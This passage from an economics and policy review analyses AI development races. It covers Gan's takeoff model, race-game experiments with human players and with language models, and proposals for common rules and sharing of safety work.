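The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each laboratory chooses a share for capability research, keeps that share for the whole race and gives customers the rest.

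In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories choose. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. But better AI models help with the research, so the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. If half of all compute is used for research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three. Cutting the research share to 25 percent delays the end by only about four months, because a slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more chips.

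Delay affects the danger in two opposite ways. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been, but a slower laboratory also spends more months running each dangerous system. Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard accumulated over the takeoff period. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, this value would be negative and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

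A laboratory that survives the period keeps its existing business, worth B, and may also win a commercial prize, worth Π. Gan sets the prize at three times B. A disaster at any laboratory leaves every laboratory with nothing.

### When a laboratory accepts another month of delay

Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost of waiting another month is that income arrives later, which lowers its value by r, or 0.25 percent. This is why the threshold given earlier is 0.25 percentage points of accumulated hazard.

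A laboratory that decides alone also has to consider the prize. If three laboratories are level, each with a business worth 1, and the prize is worth 3, each expects its own business plus a third of the prize, or 2 in all. Under the contest function described earlier, arriving a month sooner raises a laboratory's chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points when κ is 0.075. That increase is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the laboratory's expected total, and earlier income adds another 0.25 percent.

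Against this gain of 2.75 percent, the laboratory sets only the hazard from its own systems, which is a third of the total. It keeps speeding up until a third of the value of a month reaches 2.75 percent, so the full value must reach 8.25 percent before it will accept any delay. For N laboratories, the same comparison gives

value of a month / N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and so

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

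Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB), which is one half in this case. Gan rounds the result to 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest for the prize 7.5.

### Racing compared with a common rule

The table shows what these thresholds imply for three laboratories. The 37 months in the second row come from Gan's formula for arrival times, and the other figures are Gan's own.

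| How the laboratories decide | Share of compute in research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, as in a race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separately, but each counts all the hazard from its research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separately, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| By a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
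| By a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it is removed before the hazard externality, but only 39 percent if it is removed after. The order matters because a laboratory that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Racing at 50 percent therefore requires both forces. Gan also reports the average of the two figures, 65 percent.

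By Gan's payoff formula, each laboratory's expected payoff would be about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in the race, because survival is much more likely. But each would gain by speeding up while the others kept to the rule, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete pause, but the takeoff period can still end in 69 months because total compute grows almost 2,900-fold in that time. By the end, 0.06 percent of total compute is more than three times what racing laboratories use for research at the start. If investors bought fewer chips because AI was improving more slowly, the period would last much longer. Gan lists the fixed growth of compute as one of the model's limits.

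### Publishing every capability finding

Suppose the laboratories publish all their capability findings immediately, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form. They then share one frontier, and any laboratory's research advances them all equally.

Since every laboratory arrives on the same date, research no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, which is one in three for each. The shared date also changes how each laboratory weighs danger against earlier income. In the ordinary race, a laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival while adding to only one of three separate hazards. On a shared frontier, extra research that brings the common arrival date forward by a month adds the whole value of a month to the hazard, and the laboratory gains only r. It therefore wants to slow down until the value of a month is r, the same as under the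 common rule.

Gan describes this as removing the hazard externality. The research still endangers the other laboratories, but it now also brings their income forward. All the laboratories face the same balance of risks and benefits, so they agree on the best speed. Removing the contest alone would leave them at 0.33 percent research, and this second effect lowers that to 0.06 percent.

Their agreement depends on the laboratories being identical. Suppose one is more impatient than the rest, meaning it discounts later income at a higher rate. By the same equations, it would keep adding research until the value of a month reached its own discount rate. The others could cut their own research to nothing, but they could not take back what the impatient laboratory had published, so it would set the speed for everyone.

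Gan gives three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

- A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, so part of the contest returns. With κ at 0.075, a three-month head start over two level rivals raises the chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent.
- Laboratories keep some research private, and they have the usual reasons to speed up that part of their work.
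- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Limiting publication to domestic laboratories would require some way of keeping foreigners from reading it.

Gan's result therefore gives little support to partial openness. A leader that publishes its past discoveries but keeps its current work private lets its rivals catch up and leaves every developer with a reason to get ahead again, which is what Bostrom feared. The result also holds only if nobody outside the group builds on the findings, and publishing them makes it easier for outsiders to do so.

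### Making safety research more productive

Laboratories keep racing after a safety method is published, so risk compensation, in which they respond to the added safety by taking more risks, can offset part of the method's benefit. Gan measures this offset by varying how much laboratories learn from a month of safety research.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share that laboratories choose | Actual risk |
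|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The loss of 26 to 34 percent mentioned earlier comes from the last three rows. The loss is smaller when productivity doubles than when it rises by half, because the laboratories reach the 95 percent maximum research share and can't speed up any more. Under a common rule, laboratories also speed up after a 25 percent improvement, but their risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

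The offset is only partial because the contest rewards a lead in months. In the invented example where two rivals offset the entire gain, they could double their speed without changing their odds or facing a higher risk. In Gan's model, each extra month saved requires more compute than the last and leaves less time for safety research to make later systems less dangerous.

### One laboratory slows down alone

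If one of three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule at the same share would achieve. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction. If the laboratory cuts its share to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent, and the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent under a common rule.

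Under Gan's payoff formula, the cautious laboratory lowers its own expected payoff by about a fifth when it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, because it then has almost no chance of winning the prize. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because the race is safer and the rival is more likely to win.

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals become more likely to win, and they may respond by slowing down or speeding up. A rival with little besides the prize now has less to gain from speed, so it slows. A rival with a large existing business may speed up, because its odds are closer to even and a head start now changes them more. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to the value of the existing business, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories. This is always true with two laboratories. With three laboratories and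 a prize worth three times B, a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

Each company promised four layers of checks. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team will confirm that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

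The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Each laboratory can still choose its own research share and gains as much from a head start as before. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

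The audits could still reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety work, and Gan's results suggest by how much. If every laboratory used 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent, racing laboratories would put all the remaining 75 percent into research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk would be 4 percent. The accord does not require an increase that large.

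The model doesn't include audits, so it can't show what would happen if an auditor found something serious. The promised monitoring covers training, and a company might delay a training run while it fixed a problem. If every company did this, it would work like a limit on speed. But the accord contains no penalties, and a company that feared losing its lead would have a reason to choose the quickest fix.

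The accord also provides little of the information about rivals that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The auditors report to each company's own board, and companies do not have to publish the results.

A common rule on the share of compute used for research would need a different agreement, which competition law might prevent. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. The research rule would free compute for customers but delay better models, and Gan does not claim that exempting it would be harmless.

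### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's main inputs are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including the three laboratories, the 18 months and the 75 percent risk at full speed. Another is that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. The rest of the analysis depends on the benefit of delay, which is therefore based on a guess about regulation.

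The speed of the race is an assumption too. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. The model therefore predicts how much laboratories racing at that speed would slow down under other rules, but not the 18 months or the 75 percent. This choice of κ also explains why the contest has such a large effect, since the contest has to account for whatever part of that speed discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. If κ stays the same and the prize is a quarter of everything at stake instead of half, racing laboratories use only 8 percent of their compute for research, and the risk is 49 percent.

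A lower starting risk weakens the results but doesn't reverse them. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to 4 percent. The contest then accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because the laboratories would race faster than the assumed speed even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but a reader who accepts the survey figures can't use the model to attribute the race mainly to the prize.

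The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same total risk in fewer months, so each extra month of running a dangerous system adds more risk, and delay reduces risk by less. With a nine-month period, a laboratory whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better to slow almost to nothing or go as fast as possible. This matters because the median forecasts that Gan cites for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months. If κ keeps its original value, the laboratories still race at the 95 percent limit with a nine-month period, and the risk is 77 percent.

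The model fixes safety effort because serving customers earns nothing in it, and laboratories that could choose would move all their customer compute into safety. Real laboratories need income from customers to pay for their chips, and a model that included this income might give different speeds. The laboratories also choose their research shares only once. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't respond to a rival's restraint later in the race or threaten to speed up again.

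### Splitting one pool of resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* in May 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The bureau generally limits the full text to subscribers. The public abstract gives the main results without the equations, and an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains the reasoning.

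Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. If more firms split a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger part of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each of N firms spends a fraction a of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and its system works safely with probability 1 − a. Losing and disaster are both worth nothing. If a firm spends 1 percent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by (N − 1)/N percent and its chance of a safe system falls by a/(1 − a) percent. These are equal when

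a = (N − 1)/(2N − 1).

With two firms, each spends a third of its budget on speed. That share rises to 40 percent with three firms and 44 percent with five, and the risk of disaster rises by the same amounts. Splitting the same pool of money among more firms would raise the risk more if safety depended on the amount spent, because the winner would have only its own small safety budget.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms stays below the critical number mentioned earlier. Once there are more, each firm expects a loss but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

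Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 200, and the risk of disaster is 15 percent. Two equal firms each expect 42.5 from the prize and −30 from the disaster, which leaves 12.5. With three firms, the expected prize falls to 28.3, and each expects −1.7. All three would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out while the other two continued would expect −30, so it stays in. The critical number of firms lies between two and three, even though the risk stays the same. If extra firms also make the race more dangerous, as in the working paper, the expected loss grows faster.

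In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players similarly deploy at an expected loss because each expects the other to go ahead. Their loss comes from the size of the prize and of the disaster, whereas here a crowded market can produce a loss by reducing each firm's chance of winning. Gan's laboratories never face an expected loss from completing the takeoff period, because the worst that can happen to them is losing their business and the prize, and surviving is always worth something.

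### What the critical number means for policy

The critical number also determines whether larger budgets raise or lower the risk, so restricting compute can help or harm safety. According to UChicago Harris, larger budgets may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then put some of the extra resources into safety. Firms may do this because they expect to gain from AGI and so have something to protect. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

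The economists also see a role for a public AI project that puts safety before speed. It could be a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. This is an unusual case where adding a competitor reduces the danger, but only if the project stays cautious when its rivals get ahead. A government that feared a foreign rival might abandon that caution.

According to the same article, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down only partly, and the cautious laboratory loses. The two models agree more closely about common rules. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may call for regulation partly because it would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Gan's laboratories have the same motive, because they gain a lot under a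 common rule.

### Why models disagree about an extra competitor

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raised the risk but sometimes lowered it. Economic models also disagree about the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, finds that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful.

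In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a new technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown level it destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is stricter than its rivals therefore gives up power without making anybody safer, and in equilibrium all the players choose the same level. The player that values winning most determines how strict they can be.

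With more players, a player that slightly loosens its safety precautions is less likely to change who wins, while its own loss from a disaster stays almost the same. In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a disaster, and strength matters a great deal to the outcome. The risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium is then 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. Complete recklessness is also an equilibrium with any number of players.

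Gan's answer depends on how much of the hazard each laboratory creates. In the main version, the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so each new laboratory reduces the part of the hazard that every laboratory takes into account. Gan also considers a version in which each laboratory's hazard stays the same when others join. The table shows how much a month of delay must be worth before a laboratory accepts it.

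| Laboratories | Threshold, fixed total hazard | Research share | Risk | Threshold, fixed hazard per laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

If the total hazard is fixed, every added laboratory makes the others race harder, but if the hazard per laboratory is fixed, the threshold peaks at three laboratories. A fourth gives each laboratory more competitors to overtake, but it also lowers each one's chance of the prize, so its existing business makes up more of what it would lose in a disaster. Each laboratory may slow down slightly as a result. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories, because more laboratories could cause a disaster.

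Gan's model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add laboratories in different ways, so they can differ on whether an added laboratory makes each one race harder. In Gan's model, a new laboratory brings its own compute and the others keep theirs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, and each firm spends a larger share of its smaller budget on speed.

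Breaking up a company or merging two is closer to their version, because total resources stay roughly the same. A start-up with new investors is closer to Gan's second version, where a new developer adds danger of its own but may not make its rivals more reckless. Polborn's result fits best if all developers use much the same technology and would discover the same fatal flaw at the same level of power. One more developer at that level would then add no danger, whereas in Gan's second version another developer always adds some.

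## How people and language models behave in race games

Most of the models described so far assume that developers work out which choice has the highest payoff and make it. Two 2026 studies tested a race game, one on people and the other on language models, and neither group behaved much as equilibrium calculations imply. Both experiments adapt a game from *To regulate or not*, in which players copy whoever is earning more instead of calculating their best choice.

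### A race in which developers copy success

In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures or skips them. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost of 1, while an unsafe one moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing. Two rivals share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Income per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4/2 − 1 = 1 |
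| Safe | Unsafe | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 4/2 = 2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, which two developers split if they finish together. A developer that always skips the procedures has a fixed chance p, the setback risk, of losing everything it earned.

Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In a population of 100, a developer with payoff f switches to the strategy of one with payoff g with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(g − f))), where β measures how reliably developers copy success. Developers also occasionally try a random strategy.

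In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Earnings are averaged per round, so a developer that finishes sooner earns more per round from the prize. If a safe developer would earn 1 per round by winning the whole prize, two safe developers racing each other earn 0.5 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 1.5(1 − p), and its rival earns almost nothing. Two unsafe developers earn 0.75(1 − p) each.

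Two unsafe developers therefore earn less than two safe ones once the setback risk passes 33 percent, but unsafe development still spreads when the risk is below 78 percent. At 78 percent, a developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often earns the same whether it is safe or unsafe. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma between 33 and 67 percent and a stag hunt above 67 percent. Between 67 and 78 percent, a safe population would be in equilibrium, but copying tends to lead developers away from it.

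In a race of a million rounds, the prize hardly matters and the income from each round decides the result. If nobody monitors safety, two unsafe developers earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk, and two safe ones earn 1 each, so both earn more by skipping safety procedures when the risk is below 50 percent. But conditional developers do better than unsafe ones once the risk passes 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, caution spreads although developers would earn more without it, and *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging risk-taking in that range.

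"Socially preferable" in this model means only that developers earn more on average, since the payoffs leave out everyone else. The two cases in which unsafe development comes out ahead also depend on particular assumptions:

- In the short race, unsafe development is better below 33 percent because the model counts a prize that arrives sooner as a larger one. If it counted total earnings per race, two unsafe developers would share the same prize at a higher risk, and safety would be better at almost any risk.
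- In the long race, a conditional developer that meets an unsafe rival copies its unsafe moves from the second round on, but the payoff formula gives it no setback risk. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent and the excess of caution would disappear.

With five developers in a short race, unsafe development spreads until the risk reaches 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. In a supplement to the paper, a setback can also harm the safe rival. This changes nothing in the short race, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose.

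In a later version of the game, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. In a short race, a penalty strong enough to stop both developers makes safe behavior spread wherever safety benefits them jointly. Unlike rewards, penalties can also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. One reward Han and colleagues mention is an exchange of knowledge, which is the closest these games come to sharing safety work, but in the model it makes the rival faster without making it safer.

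*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who each race only their neighbours in a network. If all developers have the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. If a few have far more rivals than the rest, unsafe development becomes much less common in both short and long races. This finding may not apply to a race between a handful of laboratories, because the simulated populations contain between 100 and about 1,000 developers.

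### The race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reported how people played a version of this race. The researchers recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company in a single race against one anonymous opponent.

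In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step of 1.0 and an unsafe step of 1.5. They earned the round incomes in the table above and could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

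Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Its probability was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent cap faced a 30 percent risk.

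Many people started unsafe and then responded to their opponent, which the researchers' original model had not predicted. To interpret this, they added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. In equilibrium with all four strategies, players choose unsafe in every round at caps of 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, both players use the conditional strategy that starts safe, so neither ever chooses unsafe.

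People did neither. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time under both the 60 percent and 90 percent caps.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. People were no safer under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between six gambles, did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

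The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing the first results. In a simple comparison, people chose unsafe significantly more often under this cap than under either of the others. But the groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the group with the 10 percent cap, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. The differences between the caps were not significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and accounted for people playing in pairs.

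The researchers also fitted their evolutionary model to the data. In the best fit, players have only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switch at random, so the model matches people's behaviour partly by making payoffs matter less. The experiment could not test copying directly, because each person played once and never saw how other pairs had done.

### What came before an unsafe choice

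The main findings, about how people reacted to events during the race, come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after the registered tests had failed. The table shows the estimates from their fullest regression as effects on a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe.

| What had happened | Chance of choosing unsafe | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's last choice was unsafe | 65% | 0.002 |
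| The player was one full step behind | 57% | 0.048 |
| The player's own first choice was unsafe | 55% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first figure is for a player who is level with the opponent and whose last choice was safe. The second is for rounds after both players chose safely. An unsafe choice in the first round is a significant predictor only in a simpler regression that leaves out the other events, where it raises the chance to 57 percent.

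The effect named in the paper's title is its least secure finding. The same estimates imply that after a round in which both players chose unsafe, a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe would fall to about 45 percent for a player one step behind. Players chose unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so only a minority of rounds followed one in which both players chose safe. When the regression estimates a single effect of race position across all rounds, players who were behind appear slightly more likely to choose safe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

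Players who often choose the unsafe option tend to get ahead and then keep choosing it, which could hide a real effect of being behind. The experiment therefore doesn't show that falling behind makes people safer, and it gives little evidence for or against the prediction that players who are behind gamble.

Players respond more strongly to the opponent's last choice, but the estimated size of this response depends on the method. The registered regression, which was designed to test attitudes to risk, allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout the race. In that regression, an unsafe choice by the opponent raises a player's chance of choosing unsafely from 50 percent to only 57 percent (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs settling into a habit rather than from players responding to each other. Pairing players with computer opponents that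 make unsafe moves at random times would separate the two explanations.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. Five were small, fast models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI and three Gemini Flash models from Google. The other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which produced 60 records per model and 420 in all, to compare with 340 human records.

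Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

Pham and colleagues report the five smaller models' rates separately for each risk cap. The table compares these rates with the four-strategy equilibrium and with people's choices from the second round on.

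| Player | Unsafe at 10% cap | At 60% cap | At 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played safe more often as the risk rose, though the increase was much smaller than the equilibrium predicts, and the two OpenAI models barely changed. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, choosing unsafe almost every time at the 10 percent cap and almost never at 90 percent. It chose unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, which suggests that it also played safe at 60 percent. If so, it made the choices that earn two identical players the most, because two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones at any cap above about 13 percent.

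To compare whole races, Pham and colleagues grouped the records by the players' moves and positions in the first five rounds and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11. GPT-5-nano's races fell almost entirely into three mostly safe patterns, and Claude Opus 5's into only two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half its races fitted none of the patterns, so a model can be close to the human average and still play very differently from people.

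Some of this contrast arises because the human records come from 340 different people, while the 60 records for each language model come from one system answering similar prompts. Each model's records are closer to one person playing 60 times, so a narrower range of behaviour is expected.

The players also reacted to different information. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's moves and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last choice accounted for 48 percent of that reliance for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices followed the gap between the players more closely. But the model trained on people's moves classified their choices with a balanced accuracy of 54 percent, where guessing would give 50, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

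A few words in the prompt could affect language models' choices more than the rules of the race. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for risk, measured with a gamble task, made almost no difference to their choices. These results are not equivalent, because the prompt works as an instruction, while the gamble task measures an attitude that a person already has.

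A language model can also return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of their seven main models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. They did not report the same test for the main models, so a safe move by one of those is weak evidence that it weighed the risk.

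In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. But adding players also lowered the payoff from playing safe, because the market stayed worth 4 per round. When everyone played safe, each player gained 0.33 per round in a three-player race and lost 0.2 in a five-player race.

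### What these experiments leave out

In both experiments, unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, so the results can't show whether players would be more or less careful if their mistakes could also ruin a rival.

Because only winners face a setback, the loser can also expect more points than the winner at the 90 percent cap. If one player is always unsafe and the other starts safe and then copies the first, the unsafe player wins by half a step and expects about 12 points after accounting for the setback risk. The other player loses the race but keeps about 17 points from the round incomes. Some players may therefore have preferred to come second, which makes the game a poor model of a race where losers share in the disaster.

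The stakes were small too. People received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, and the language models had nothing of their own at stake. The human participants also had no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to, and no earlier race to learn from.

Neither experiment let players share safety work. The instructions gave the human players two choices, safe and unsafe, and no way to message the opponent or pass them anything. The language models had the same two choices, and Pham and colleagues list communication among the features their game omits. The human study suggests that future work add transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown, but it doesn't suggest adding shared safety methods.

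### A race with a method to share

A simple experiment could add the missing option by changing two rules. Under the first change, a setback for either player would make both players lose everything. The computer would draw separately for each player at the end of the race, regardless of who won, to determine whether that player had a setback. Without this change, a player would have no selfish reason to make an opponent safer.

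The second change would give one player, chosen at random, a safety method that lowers that player's risk cap from 60 to 40 percent. The experiment would need three groups. In the first, the owner keeps the method. In the second, the computer gives the opponent a copy before the first round. In the third, the owner decides whether to give the opponent a copy.

Comparing the first two groups would measure risk compensation, because chance alone would determine whether the opponent had the method. The third group would show how often owners share when they know the opponent may use the extra safety to go faster.

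If both players chose unsafe 56 percent of the time, as people did under the 60 percent cap, the chance of a shared setback would be about 48 percent without copying and 40 percent with it. The opponent would have to choose unsafe 84 percent of the time to cancel the whole benefit, which is possible only if the method is fairly weak. If the method halved the cap to 30 percent, even an opponent who always chose unsafe couldn't cancel the benefit.

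People's choices varied a lot in the human experiment, so a small study could easily miss partial risk compensation. Suppose opponents offset a third of the benefit by raising their unsafe choices from 56 to about 65 percent. With the same variation between people, each group would need roughly 105 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A study with three groups would need about 630 people, nearly twice the number in that experiment's main analysis.

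A fourth group could have the same sharing choice as the third, but with a limit on the number of unsafe moves. In the earlier example of two rivals with different safety knowledge, a speed limit made it worthwhile for the leader to share. If people respond to that incentive, owners in this group should share more often than those in the third.
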